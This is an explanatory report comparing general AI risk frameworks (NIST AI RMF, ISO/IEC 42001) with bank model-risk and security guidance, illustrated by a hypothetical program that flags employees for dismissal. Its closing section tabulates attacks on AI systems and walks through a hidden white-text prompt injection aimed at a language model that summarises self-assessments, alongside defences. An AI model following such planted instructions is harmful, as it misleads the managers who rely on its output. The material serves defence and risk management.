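# What general AI risk management frameworks cover, and what they leave open, in high-stakes uses

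## What is a general AI risk management framework?

An AI risk management framework is a published set of processes for identifying, measuring and treating the risks of an organisation's AI systems. Governments and standards bodies publish these frameworks. The best known in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (NIST AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, issued in January 2023. It is general because NIST wrote it for any use of AI by organisations of any size and in any sector, so a bank, a hospital and a video game maker can all follow it.

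NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. A chatbot that often misstates a shop's opening hours may therefore pose less risk than a system that very occasionally leads a hospital to overlook a tumour.

NIST gives no formula for combining the two. A common method is to multiply them. For example, a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $10,000 both give an expected loss of $1,000. This works reasonably well for money, but less well when the harm falls on a person. A 1% chance of losing a job and a 10% chance of losing a bonus are not obviously interchangeable, even if someone has assigned values to the job and the bonus that make the products equal.

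A company's ordinary risk register lists threats to the company. NIST counts harm to individuals, groups, communities, society and the environment, as well as to the organisation that runs the system. It defines an AI system just as broadly, as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition includes a program that only ranks employees.

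### Frameworks, standards, guidance and laws

Organisations that use AI encounter four kinds of instrument, which differ in who issues them and in the consequences of ignoring them.

| Kind | Example | Who issues it | What happens if an organisation ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | NIST AI RMF | A public agency with no power to enforce it | Nothing directly, though a customer may demand it in a contract |
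| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | The organisation cannot get or keep a certificate |
| Supervisory guidance | US guidance on model risk in banks | A regulator, for the firms it supervises | Examiners may question the firm's controls; the guidance is not itself a law |
| Law | EU AI Act | A legislature | Authorities can impose fines and other penalties |

These instruments also cover different things. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. The EU AI Act regulates particular AI systems, and the firms that supply or use them, according to each system's intended purpose. NIST's framework covers how an organisation manages risk over the life of a system. Auditors certifying a company under ISO/IEC 42001 examine its management arrangements.

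Even "risk" means different things in different frameworks. Under the EU Act, a stand-alone system is high-risk mainly because its purpose is on a list that lawmakers drew up in advance. An organisation that follows NIST assesses the risk in its own setting and keeps measuring it. For this reason, Dhiman warns against reading too much into "crosswalks", the popular tables that match the clauses of one instrument to those of another. They help avoid duplicate paperwork, but they can give the impression that one instrument can replace another. For example, an employer's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that its software meets the requirements of the EU Act.

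The line between voluntary and binding is sometimes blurred. Dhiman notes that US agencies and procurement offices increasingly treat NIST's framework as an expected baseline. Legislators can also give it legal weight, as Colorado did in its original AI law, which made the framework one basis for a defence. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

Three of NIST's neighbours in this field come up often enough to need a short introduction.

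The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is the first certifiable standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. Accredited bodies issue the certificates, which typically last three years with an audit every year. A certificate covers an organisation's processes, not a product or a decision.

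ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. It contains only guidance, so organizations cannot be certified against it. NIST took part of its definition of risk from ISO 31000, which is one reason its vocabulary overlaps with ISO's.

US banking guidance on model risk began earlier than either. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. The main safeguard is validation, a critical check of whether a model performs as intended for its purpose and where its limits lie. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, applies its current model-risk principles to systems that are neither generative nor agentic. It has given its examiners a separate framework for generative systems, which produce text, images or code, and agentic systems, which carry out actions with some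 independence.

### Where NIST's framework came from

Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST issued a request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and then two drafts. The work took 18 months and involved more than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, a page on NIST's AI resource site. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023.

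NIST describes its framework as "voluntary, rights-preserving, non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic". "Use-case agnostic" means that NIST wrote it without a particular application in mind, so the same text serves a company that recommends songs and a company that decides which employees to dismiss. That breadth probably made agreement easier, because organisations in very different lines of business can agree that somebody should test a system and record the results. They would have had a much harder time agreeing on how many errors are too many.

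The document has two parts. The first covers how to think about risk, who the relevant people are and what makes an AI system trustworthy. The second contains the "core", a set of desired outcomes under four functions that NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage.

A framework this general needs adapting before anyone can use it. NIST does this through profiles, which are versions of a general framework adapted to one sector, technology or use. It published its Generative AI Profile on July 26, 2024. The profile covers twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or makes worse, and proposes more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the four functions. A profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage, with a concept note released on April 7, 2026, according to NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Neither profile is specific to employment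 decisions.

### Where the revision stands

Version 1.0 of NIST's framework is still the current version. NIST describes it as "being revised" on its main page for the framework and says on its resource site that a revised version is in progress. Several websites wrongly report that version 2.0 is already out.

In 2023, NIST called its framework a living document and planned to review it formally, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028. Under NIST's numbering rule, a minor revision would be version 1.1 and a major one would be version 2.0.

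The current revision also has a political origin. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had promoted the framework, but the framework never depended on the order and was unaffected when President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. On July 23, 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan. NIST's listed tasks under the plan include revising the framework to eliminate references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

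It is hard to tell how far the instruction to delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion will change the NIST framework. Version 1.0 lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among its seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, and a revision could keep, reword or remove it. The practical effect on employers may be smaller than it looks. Removing the characteristic would take away a prompt to check for bias, but employers would still be bound by discrimination law, which applies whatever a voluntary framework contains.

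US federal documents now use two terms for AI, which adds to the confusion. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" in their reports, websites and policy documents, but that the term currently covers exactly the systems that the statutory definition of AI already covered. Agencies need not rewrite existing documents. In a recent federal paper, "SI" therefore means ordinary AI, including quite simple software, and not a hypothetical machine that outthinks people. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on September 30, 2026, uses the new term as its title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under the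 old one.

### High-stakes uses, and an example

A use of AI is high-stakes if the AI's output can seriously affect a person's livelihood, liberty, health or access to essential services. EU lawmakers apply a similar idea in their list of high-risk purposes, which includes employment, education, creditworthiness, law enforcement and migration.

Whether an AI system is high-stakes depends on how it is used, not on the software itself. A program that scores employees is low-stakes when a manager uses it to plan training courses, but high-stakes when the manager uses it to choose whom to dismiss. Technical sophistication doesn't determine the stakes either. The OCC tells its bank examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

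Dismissal is a good test of what a general framework can do because the harm is serious and easy to understand. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees buys a program from a vendor. The program uses records of attendance, output and customer ratings to score each employee, and flags some of the lowest scorers for dismissal. A personnel manager looks at each flag and decides whether to dismiss the employee.

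The vendor here is the developer, the party that builds or supplies an AI system, and the employer is the deployer, the party that uses it. A company that writes its own scoring software is both. Neither party sees the whole risk. The vendor knows how it built the program and what data it tested it on, but may have intended the scores for coaching or bonuses, while the employer knows that people will lose their jobs over the scores but may know little about how the program produces them. NIST cautioned that deployers may not realise their particular use carries risks the developer never considered, and that developers may not be open about how they measured risk. It says all parties share responsibility for a system that is fit for its purpose, which is sensible but does not tell an employer what to do when the vendor declines to share its test results.

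Employees have the most to lose in this example, but they have no part in choosing, buying or operating the program, and they may not know that it exists. NIST observes that the people a system may harm are not always its direct users, and that a harm may affect some groups differently from others. The ratings in the example could easily have such unequal effects if customers rate some groups of employees more harshly than others for the same service.

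NIST notes that people often perceive AI systems as more objective than humans, whether or not they are. A manager who shares that belief may treat the program's flag as an established fact when it is only an estimate. To know whether the program improves on managers' unaided judgement, the company would need a baseline for how often they dismissed the wrong people before they had the software. NIST considers such baselines necessary but difficult to construct, because people and AI systems perform the same task in different ways. Few employers are likely to have kept records of such mistakes.

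### Managing a risk and justifying a use

Suppose the employer does everything well. It names an executive who is accountable for the program. It tests the scores against careful assessments of the same employees, group by group, and learns how often the program flags someone whose work is satisfactory. It restricts access to the data, keeps records and watches for changes. The company then knows its risk and has reduced it, but it still has to decide whether to use these scores to help determine whom to dismiss.

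That decision depends instead on how many wrongful flags are tolerable given what the company gains, whether attendance and customer ratings are fair grounds for firing someone, and what the company owes an employee who disputes the result. Two companies could run the same program, measure the same error rate and reach opposite decisions while both following NIST's framework faithfully, because NIST lets each organisation decide, within the law, how much risk to accept. ISO/IEC 42001 takes much the same approach. Dhiman observes that the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, from a contract or, in the EU, from law.

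The two tasks are connected because good risk management supplies much of the evidence for deciding whether to approve a use. Nobody can responsibly approve the use of a program whose error rate nobody has measured. Sometimes the evidence is nearly enough to decide, as when testing shows that the scores predict performance no better than chance. The decision is harder when the program works fairly well. More testing will narrow the estimate of how many people it wrongly flags, but the company could know the exact number and still not know whether it may dismiss people on this basis.

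## What do NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 ask an organisation to do?

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 describe much the same routine. An organisation decides who is responsible for its AI systems, works out what each system is for and whom it could harm, tests it, acts on the results, and repeats the work as things change. The main difference is that NIST offers advice an organisation can follow as much as it likes, while ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements that an auditor can check.

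### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the main content of the framework's second part, divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. These contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most subcategories are single sentences describing something a well-run organisation would have in place. One reads, in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation is willing to bear to achieve its aims.

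According to NIST, these actions "do not constitute a checklist" and do not have to happen in a set order. Organisations may apply some of the subcategories or, if they have the capacity, all of them. A company that has adopted ten of the 72 subcategories and one that has adopted them all can therefore both say they follow the framework. NIST's Playbook of suggested steps is also voluntary.

NIST still expects most organisations to set up the govern function first, move on to map, and then to measure or manage, returning to earlier work when they need to. Some steps also depend on others. For example, a company must decide its risk tolerance before it can check whether a risk exceeds that tolerance.

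NIST's framework seldom specifies who should do the work. It makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, and it calls for regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's main developers. The organisation decides who does most of the other tasks, and should document who is responsible for each.

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while a team can carry out the other functions for one system at a time. Govern produces policies, an inventory of AI systems, staff training and procedures for retiring systems safely. It should also produce a fallback plan in case a supplier's high-risk system fails. Under subcategory GOVERN 1.1, the organisation should understand, manage and document the legal requirements involving AI. NIST does not list these requirements, which vary with the country and the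 use, so an employer or a lender still needs a lawyer to identify them.

GOVERN 3.2 calls for policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations", meaning the different ways people and AI systems share a task. At one bank, a loan officer might read a program's score and then decide, while at another the program might decide and an officer might check a sample of its refusals. The policy should make clear which of these jobs the officer has. NIST placed this subcategory in a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST's revision may remove that heading, but GOVERN 3.2 does not mention those subjects, so NIST could keep it under another heading.

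In the map function, a team describes the system in its setting. MAP 1.1 covers the system's intended purposes, its possible benefits, the laws, norms and expectations that apply, and where the organisation plans to deploy it. The team should also consider who the users are, what they expect, how the system could help or harm people, and its own assumptions. The organisation also sets its risk tolerance in this function, under MAP 1.5, and examines the financial and other harm that errors could cause.

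Under MAP 3.5, the organisation should define, assess and document human oversight. Assessing it is probably the hardest of the three, because finding out whether a manager who reviews every output ever catches a mistake takes more work than writing a rule that requires the review.

NIST recommends consulting people outside the team, potentially including communities the system may affect, and accepts that the amount of consultation will vary with the level of risk. By the end of the map function, the organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" about designing, developing or deploying the system. For example, a hospital considering software that sorts scans by urgency might stop at this point if it learns that the vendor tested the software only on adults, since half of the hospital's patients are children.

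If the hospital goes ahead, it will usually move on to the measure function. NIST asks organisations to test a system before deployment and regularly during operation, in conditions similar to those in which people will use it. Testers should start with the most significant risks and document their test data, metrics and tools, as well as any risks they will not or cannot measure. Otherwise, readers might assume that the testers had ruled out any risk missing from the results. Thirteen subcategories cover the evaluation itself, including validity, security, privacy and environmental impact.

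The difference in wording between these subcategories matters for high-stakes uses. MEASURE 2.6, on safety, includes demonstrating that the system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its safeguards. MEASURE 2.11 only has the organisation evaluate fairness and bias and document the results.

Suppose a lender finds that its program refuses creditworthy women twice as often as creditworthy men. Once the lender has documented that finding, it has done what MEASURE 2.11 describes. It still has to decide how to respond, but the measure function includes no step for comparing the disparity with a limit.

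Under MEASURE 3.3, the organisation sets up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, and uses what it learns to evaluate the system. For example, a lender that reverses a third of the refusals it reconsiders learns something about its program's error rate, although people who appeal may not be typical of everyone the program refuses. NIST does not specify who should hear an appeal or how quickly.

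The manage function begins with another decision, MANAGE 1.1, in which the organisation determines whether the system achieves its intended purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. By this point the organisation normally has test results, so it has better evidence than it did at the end of the map function. NIST gives no rule for making the decision and doesn't say who should make it, apart from a general statement that executives are responsible for decisions about AI risk.

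If a system goes ahead, the organisation ranks its risks by impact, likelihood and the resources available, then plans a response to the most serious ones. NIST's options include mitigating a risk, transferring it, avoiding it and accepting it. A lender, for example, can transfer a risk by buying insurance, but that mainly protects the lender and does not give a loan to a borrower it wrongly refused.

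Under MANAGE 2.1, an organisation considers workable alternatives that do not involve AI, which could be as simple as clearer rules for staff or a second interview. Under the MAP function, NIST also mentions an initial decision about "the need for an AI solution". That seems the better time to compare AI with the alternatives, because the organisation may not yet have signed a contract.

Under MANAGE 2.4, an organisation should give someone the responsibility and the means to override, disconnect or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". A system that does what the organisation intended but harms people does not clearly fit that description, so much depends on how carefully the team described the purpose under MAP 1.1. Almost any ranking is consistent with the purpose "rank loan applicants". Adding "by their ability to repay, without disadvantaging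 any group" gives the organisation a reason to act when the rankings turn out to be skewed.

After deployment, the organisation monitors the system, collects feedback from users, and informs affected communities about incidents and errors. It returns to the Map function when the system or its use changes.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the management-system cycle

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) uses "shall" for everything an organisation must do to conform. It has the same clause structure as the international standards for quality management and information security, so a company that already follows one of them can add AI to its existing arrangements.

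Like those standards, ISO/IEC 42001 follows a Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a web page from Danish Standards, Denmark's standards body. The organisation plans its policies and safeguards, puts them into operation, checks whether they work, and corrects those that do not.

The organisation starts planning by considering the purpose of its AI systems, working out its own role (developer or user, for example), and identifying who else has an interest in the systems. It also sets the scope of its management system, meaning the activities the requirements will apply to. The scope can be one part of a larger company, so anyone relying on a certificate should first check what it covers. It might cover the division that writes software but not the personnel department that uses it. Top management then adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.

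The centre of the planning is clause 6.1, on risk. ISO/IEC do not prescribe an order, but the steps follow naturally from one another:

1. Set criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. Identify the risks, and assess their likelihood and their potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies.
3. Compare the results with the criteria, and decide which risks to deal with first.
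4. Choose how to treat the risks, and determine which controls this requires. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a rule, a device or a review.
5. Compare these controls with the list in Annex A of the standard, to make sure that nothing necessary is missing.
6. Write a "statement of applicability", which gives the reasons for including or excluding each control.
7. Obtain approval from the designated managers for the treatment plan and for accepting the residual risks.

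Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives, according to Dhiman. They cover subjects such as AI policy, roles, data, suppliers and impact assessment. An organisation can leave out a control that it finds unnecessary in its own risk assessment, provided it documents why, and it can add controls of its own. According to a note in the standard, controls may not always have their intended effect.

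Besides the risk assessment, the organisation needs a process for assessing each AI system's impact on people. This assessment covers the potential consequences of the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse for individuals, groups and societies. It takes account of where the system is deployed, including the local law. The organisation must document the result and consider it in its risk assessment. It may also show the result to interested parties "where appropriate", but it decides who they are, so a loan applicant, for example, has no right under the standard to see the assessment of the program that refused the loan.

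ISO and IEC published a second standard in May 2025 to help with this work. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), usually known as ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should be responsible for it, how to approve and review it, and what to record. The record describes the system's intended and unintended uses, its data and models, the people it affects, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures for dealing with them. One clause covers setting thresholds for "sensitive uses" and "restricted uses". An organisation could use these thresholds to decide which proposals to send to senior managers or rule out. The annexes include a classification of harms and benefits, a template, and advice on using the guidance with ISO/IEC 42001.

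Once its plans are in place, the organisation carries out the assessments and treatments, monitors the results, audits itself, and has its top management review the whole system. When it finds that it has failed to meet a requirement, it must address the cause to prevent a recurrence.

Outside auditors who certify the organisation look for evidence that it has set risk criteria, applied them, justified the controls it left out, and obtained management's acceptance of the remaining risks. The standard does not set the criteria, so auditors have no official figure to compare them with. One hospital might accept software that misses one urgent scan in a hundred, while another might accept no more than one in a thousand, and both could be certified.

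The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 without modification on March 13, 2026. Standards bodies in its member countries had until September to adopt it by publishing or endorsing the text, and they must also withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies can still choose whether to follow it.

### How the two compare

Because the routines are so similar, an organisation can use much of the same work for both. Dhiman matches them roughly as follows.

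| Task | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Set policy and assign responsibility | Govern | Clauses 4 and 5, governance controls in Annex A |
| Assess risks and impacts | Map and measure | Clause 6.1 |
| Look after data | Map and measure | Data controls in Annex A |
| Arrange human oversight | Govern, especially human-AI configurations | Oversight controls in Annex A |
| Monitor and improve | Manage | Clauses 9 and 10 |

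Dhiman suggests setting up the management system first, using NIST's functions to handle risk within it, and treating the EU AI Act as a legal minimum. In one of Dhiman's examples, which concerns software that prioritises medical images for a radiologist, a single risk exercise supplies the results for NIST's map and measure functions, the impact assessment and the risk records required by EU law. Dhiman has not yet tested the approach in real organisations, and some of the matches between requirements are only partial. For instance, a company-wide data policy satisfies part of ISO/IEC 42001 but does not show that the data behind a particular program are good.

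NIST's subcategories GOVERN 3.2 and MAP 3.5 tell an organisation to define roles and processes for human oversight, but leave it to decide who should review an output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. The research literature has the same gap. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and compared them with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. It found that the literature calls for human oversight without specifying these details.

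Both documents cover harm to people outside the organisation, but neither does so consistently. MAP 5.1 of NIST's framework includes effects on individuals, groups, communities and society, but under MANAGE 1.4 the organisation documents the residual risks to the system's acquirers and end users. A job applicant whom the system scores is neither an acquirer nor an end user, though a careful organisation would include applicants anyway.

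Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation's risk assessment identifies risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives. A company whose objectives covered only speed and cost might overlook a harm that affected neither. The separate impact assessment makes this less likely, because it starts with the people affected and its results are used in the risk assessment.

Auditing an organisation is much easier against ISO/IEC 42001 than against NIST's framework. An auditor can check each ISO/IEC 42001 requirement and record which ones the organisation has failed to meet. NIST offers no certification, and Dhiman describes alignment with its framework as "self-attested". A customer could hire a consultant to review a supplier against NIST's subcategories, but they would first have to agree which subcategories to include and how much evidence was enough. Two suppliers that passed such reviews might therefore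 have met quite different criteria.

Neither document bans any particular use of AI. NIST's framework lets an organisation decide against a system at the end of the map function and again in the manage function. The first part of the framework also advises stopping development and deployment when risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring, until the organisation can manage them sufficiently. The organisation still judges whether its own risks are unacceptable. ISO/IEC 42001 mentions "prohibited uses of AI" in a note, as an example of the legal requirements that an organisation may need to take into account. The organisation has to consult the law wherever it operates to learn which uses are prohibited.

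## What do model-risk and security guidance check?

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for testing AI systems and protecting them from attack, but give little detail on how. More specialised guidance provides much of that detail. US bank regulators have long published guidance on checking the models that banks use, and NIST is now writing guidance on the security of AI systems. An employer outside banking doesn't have to use either, but most of the checks work as well on a program that scores employees as on one that scores borrowers.

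### Model risk in banking

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the three federal agencies that supervise most US banks, jointly issued new guidance on model risk on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually called SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, from April 2011. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the change to national banks, the OCC also withdrew a 1997 guide on examining credit-scoring models.

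The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a sum in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. Whether the dismissal program is a model depends on how it works. If the vendor used statistics to work out how attendance and ratings predict future performance, the program is a model. If it deducts ten points for each late arrival, it probably isn't, even though it could just as easily lead to an employee's dismissal.

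SR 26-2 limits model risk to financial consequences. SR 11-7 defined it in terms of "adverse consequences", without the word "financial", but its examples were also harms to the bank, such as losses and damage to its reputation. The definitions therefore cover harm to other people only indirectly. If a model wrongly refuses a mortgage to a reliable borrower, the bank loses some interest and the borrower may be unable to buy a house, but only the lost interest is clearly model risk.

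### How banks rate a model

Under SR 26-2, a model's risk depends on its inherent risk, its exposure and its purpose.

- **Inherent risk** comes from the model itself. It rises with the model's complexity and with the number and importance of its assumptions. It also depends on the quality of the inputs and on gaps in the data.
- **Exposure** is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can sometimes measure this, for example by the size of the loan portfolio that the model affects.
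- **Purpose** is a matter of judgement. Models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier than others.

Exposure and purpose together determine a model's materiality. The bank then considers the model's inherent risk alongside its materiality to assess overall model risk. The agencies give no formula for either step.

For example, a bank might use a complicated model to predict which customers will open a marketing email, and a simple one to estimate losses on $20 billion of mortgages. The email model has more inherent risk, but mistakes in the mortgage model could do far more damage, so the bank should check the mortgage model more thoroughly. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to keep the model on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material.

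Suppose the employer in the dismissal example were a large bank. The program would not affect its loans or help it meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. Apart from the possible cost of lawsuits, the bank would have little reason to rate the program as material, so it could skip most of the checks even though people lose their jobs because of it. An employer that adopts this method should probably count the consequences for employees when it rates materiality.

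The agencies also advise banks to look at the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. Suppose the company used three programs, one each for deciding bonuses, promotions and dismissals, and all three relied partly on the same customer ratings. Unfair ratings would distort all three, so an employee could lose a bonus, a promotion and a job because of them. A manager who saw three low scores might mistake them for independent evidence.

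### How validation works

SR 26-2 relies heavily on "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who understand models, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. A statistician working for the personnel director who bought the dismissal program may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing. The agencies care more about the rigour of the review than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation. The company would therefore not necessarily need a separate validation department, but it would need someone who could tell the director that the program does not work and whom the director could not ignore.

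Validation normally comes before a model's first use. The agencies allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, but the bank should then tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Probably few employers need to dismiss people so urgently that they cannot test the program first.

The guidance divides validation into three components: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring.

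To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the judgements its developers made. For the dismissal program, they might ask whether a customer's rating measures the employee's work or mostly reflects prices and queues. For models too complicated to examine this way, the agencies suggest other methods, such as interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result, or comparison with other models. If a simple formula using only an employee's output predicts performance as well as the vendor's program, the company has no obvious reason to use the more complicated one.

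Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what happened. One form is back-testing, which means running the model on past data and comparing its predictions with the known results. A lender can check whether borrowers with high scores repaid their loans. This is harder for an employer, which first has to decide what counts as good performance. It could use supervisors' reviews, but an employee's score may influence supervisors who have seen it, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

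A company that dismisses the people it flags also never learns how they would have performed had they stayed. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. The company could avoid this problem by running the program for a year without showing anyone the scores or acting on them, then comparing the scores with careful assessments of everyone's work. This would delay any benefit from the program by a year.

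Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model still performs as expected when products, activities, customers or data change. Suppose the company starts offering home delivery, and customers give delivery staff low ratings when traffic makes them late. The program still calculates scores the same way, but a low score no longer means what it did when the vendor tested the program. Statisticians call this drift. A monthly comparison of scores by type of job would show delivery staff's scores falling below those of other staff, even though their supervisors had noticed no change in their work. The company could then adjust or rebuild the model, or stop using it for delivery staff.

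Each bank sets its own threshold for acting on poor model performance, as the agencies prescribe neither a threshold nor a validation schedule. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual model validation.

Many banks, like the employer in the example, buy their models, and a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret. The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies say the same principles apply to these products. A bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outside experts validate it, and document and justify any customisation. Outcomes analysis is especially useful to a buyer because it needs only the scores and a reliable record of what happened, which the buyer can collect without the vendor's help.

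### How far the banking guidance goes

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on models. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and failing to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says instead that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The difference probably matters little, because a footnote in the joint guidance says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

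The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". In April, the agencies said they would issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request was still only planned in May, according to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). It was still only planned in June, when The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said that regulators were asking banks how they used AI. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have issued the request.

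In the meantime, OCC examiners have the agency's separate framework for such systems, released on November 4, 2026. It tells them not to treat AI as a separate risk category, because AI changes risks that banks already manage, such as credit and compliance risk. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors a bank could use to classify a system, including the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, and the impact on customers. These factors are broader than exposure and purpose in SR 26-2, since a bank could count harm to a customer even if it cost the bank nothing. The list does not mention employees, but "decision consequence" is broad enough to include a dismissal.

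The OCC's framework also suggests documenting what a system is *not* designed to do. This could help an employer that buys a score meant for coaching, because managers would have a written warning against using it to dismiss people. However, as Morrison Foerster points out, the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

### What security protects

Validators usually assume that nobody has interfered with the model or its data. Security specialists look for such interference, and they traditionally divide their work into protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability.

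Confidentiality means only authorised people can read information, such as employees' scores or sickness records. Integrity means nobody can alter information or software without authorisation. Availability means authorised people can use a system when they need it. A week-long outage of the dismissal program would do little harm, but the harm could be serious if the company lost attendance records that an employee needed to contest a dismissal.

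Suppose a supervisor with a grudge adds six false late arrivals to an employee's record in the personnel database. The program then works as designed and gives the employee a low score. Validation would be unlikely to reveal the problem, because one false record among 1,000 has almost no effect on the program's overall accuracy. Ordinary security measures have a better chance of preventing or exposing it. The company can limit who may edit attendance records, log every change with the editor's name, and compare the records with door-entry data.

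These measures work less well if the supervisor's job includes entering attendance, because a false entry by an authorised person looks the same in the database as a true one. The log would help an investigator once the employee complained, but the employee would first have to find out that lateness was the reason for the low score.

### Attacks on AI systems

The supervisor's trick would work on any database, but other attacks depend on how AI systems learn from data or follow instructions. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and of defences against them. NIST publishes a taxonomy of the field, most recently in 2025 (AI 100-2e2025). It separates predictive AI, which produces scores or classifications, from generative AI. The table gives the main classes of attack, with examples from an employer's point of view.

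| Kind of AI | Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Evasion | Alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output | An employee learns how the program counts output and records one job as ten |
| Predictive | Poisoning | Tampers with the training data or with the model during training | Someone adds false records to the vendor's training data so that the model underrates part-time staff |
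| Predictive | Privacy attack | Extracts information about the training data or the model | A customer of the vendor queries the model until it is clear whose records the vendor trained it on |
| Generative | Supply-chain attack | Compromises a component that the developer gets from elsewhere | The vendor builds on a free language model in which someone has planted a hidden behaviour |
| Generative | Direct prompting attack | Writes instructions to the system that get around its restrictions | A manager coaxes a personnel chatbot into revealing a colleague's medical records |
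| Generative | Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions in material that the system will read later | An employee hides instructions in a document submitted for a performance review |

Attackers can poison generative systems too. Whether false data counts as poisoning also depends on how it is used later. The supervisor's false entries are not poisoning when the program only uses them to score the employee, but if the vendor later retrains the program on those records, the entries become training data and could affect other employees' scores.

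The dismissal program described so far reads only numbers, so hidden instructions would not affect it. Suppose the vendor adds a language model that summarises each employee's written self-assessment for the manager. An employee could then add a sentence in white text on a white background, telling the model to describe the work as outstanding. The manager would not see the sentence, but the model would read it. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text, and they do not always distinguish between the two.

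Ordinary validation could easily miss this, because the summaries may all be accurate if the test documents contain no hidden instructions. Security testers would plant instructions in sample documents and see whether the model followed them. The company could also strip out hidden text before the model reads a document, and prevent the summary from changing anyone's score automatically. None of this is a complete defence, because an employee can write instructions in visible text and make them look like part of the self-assessment.

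If the employer were a bank, SR 26-2 would cover the statistical score but not the language model's summary next to it, even though the manager would probably read both before deciding.

### NIST's draft security guidance

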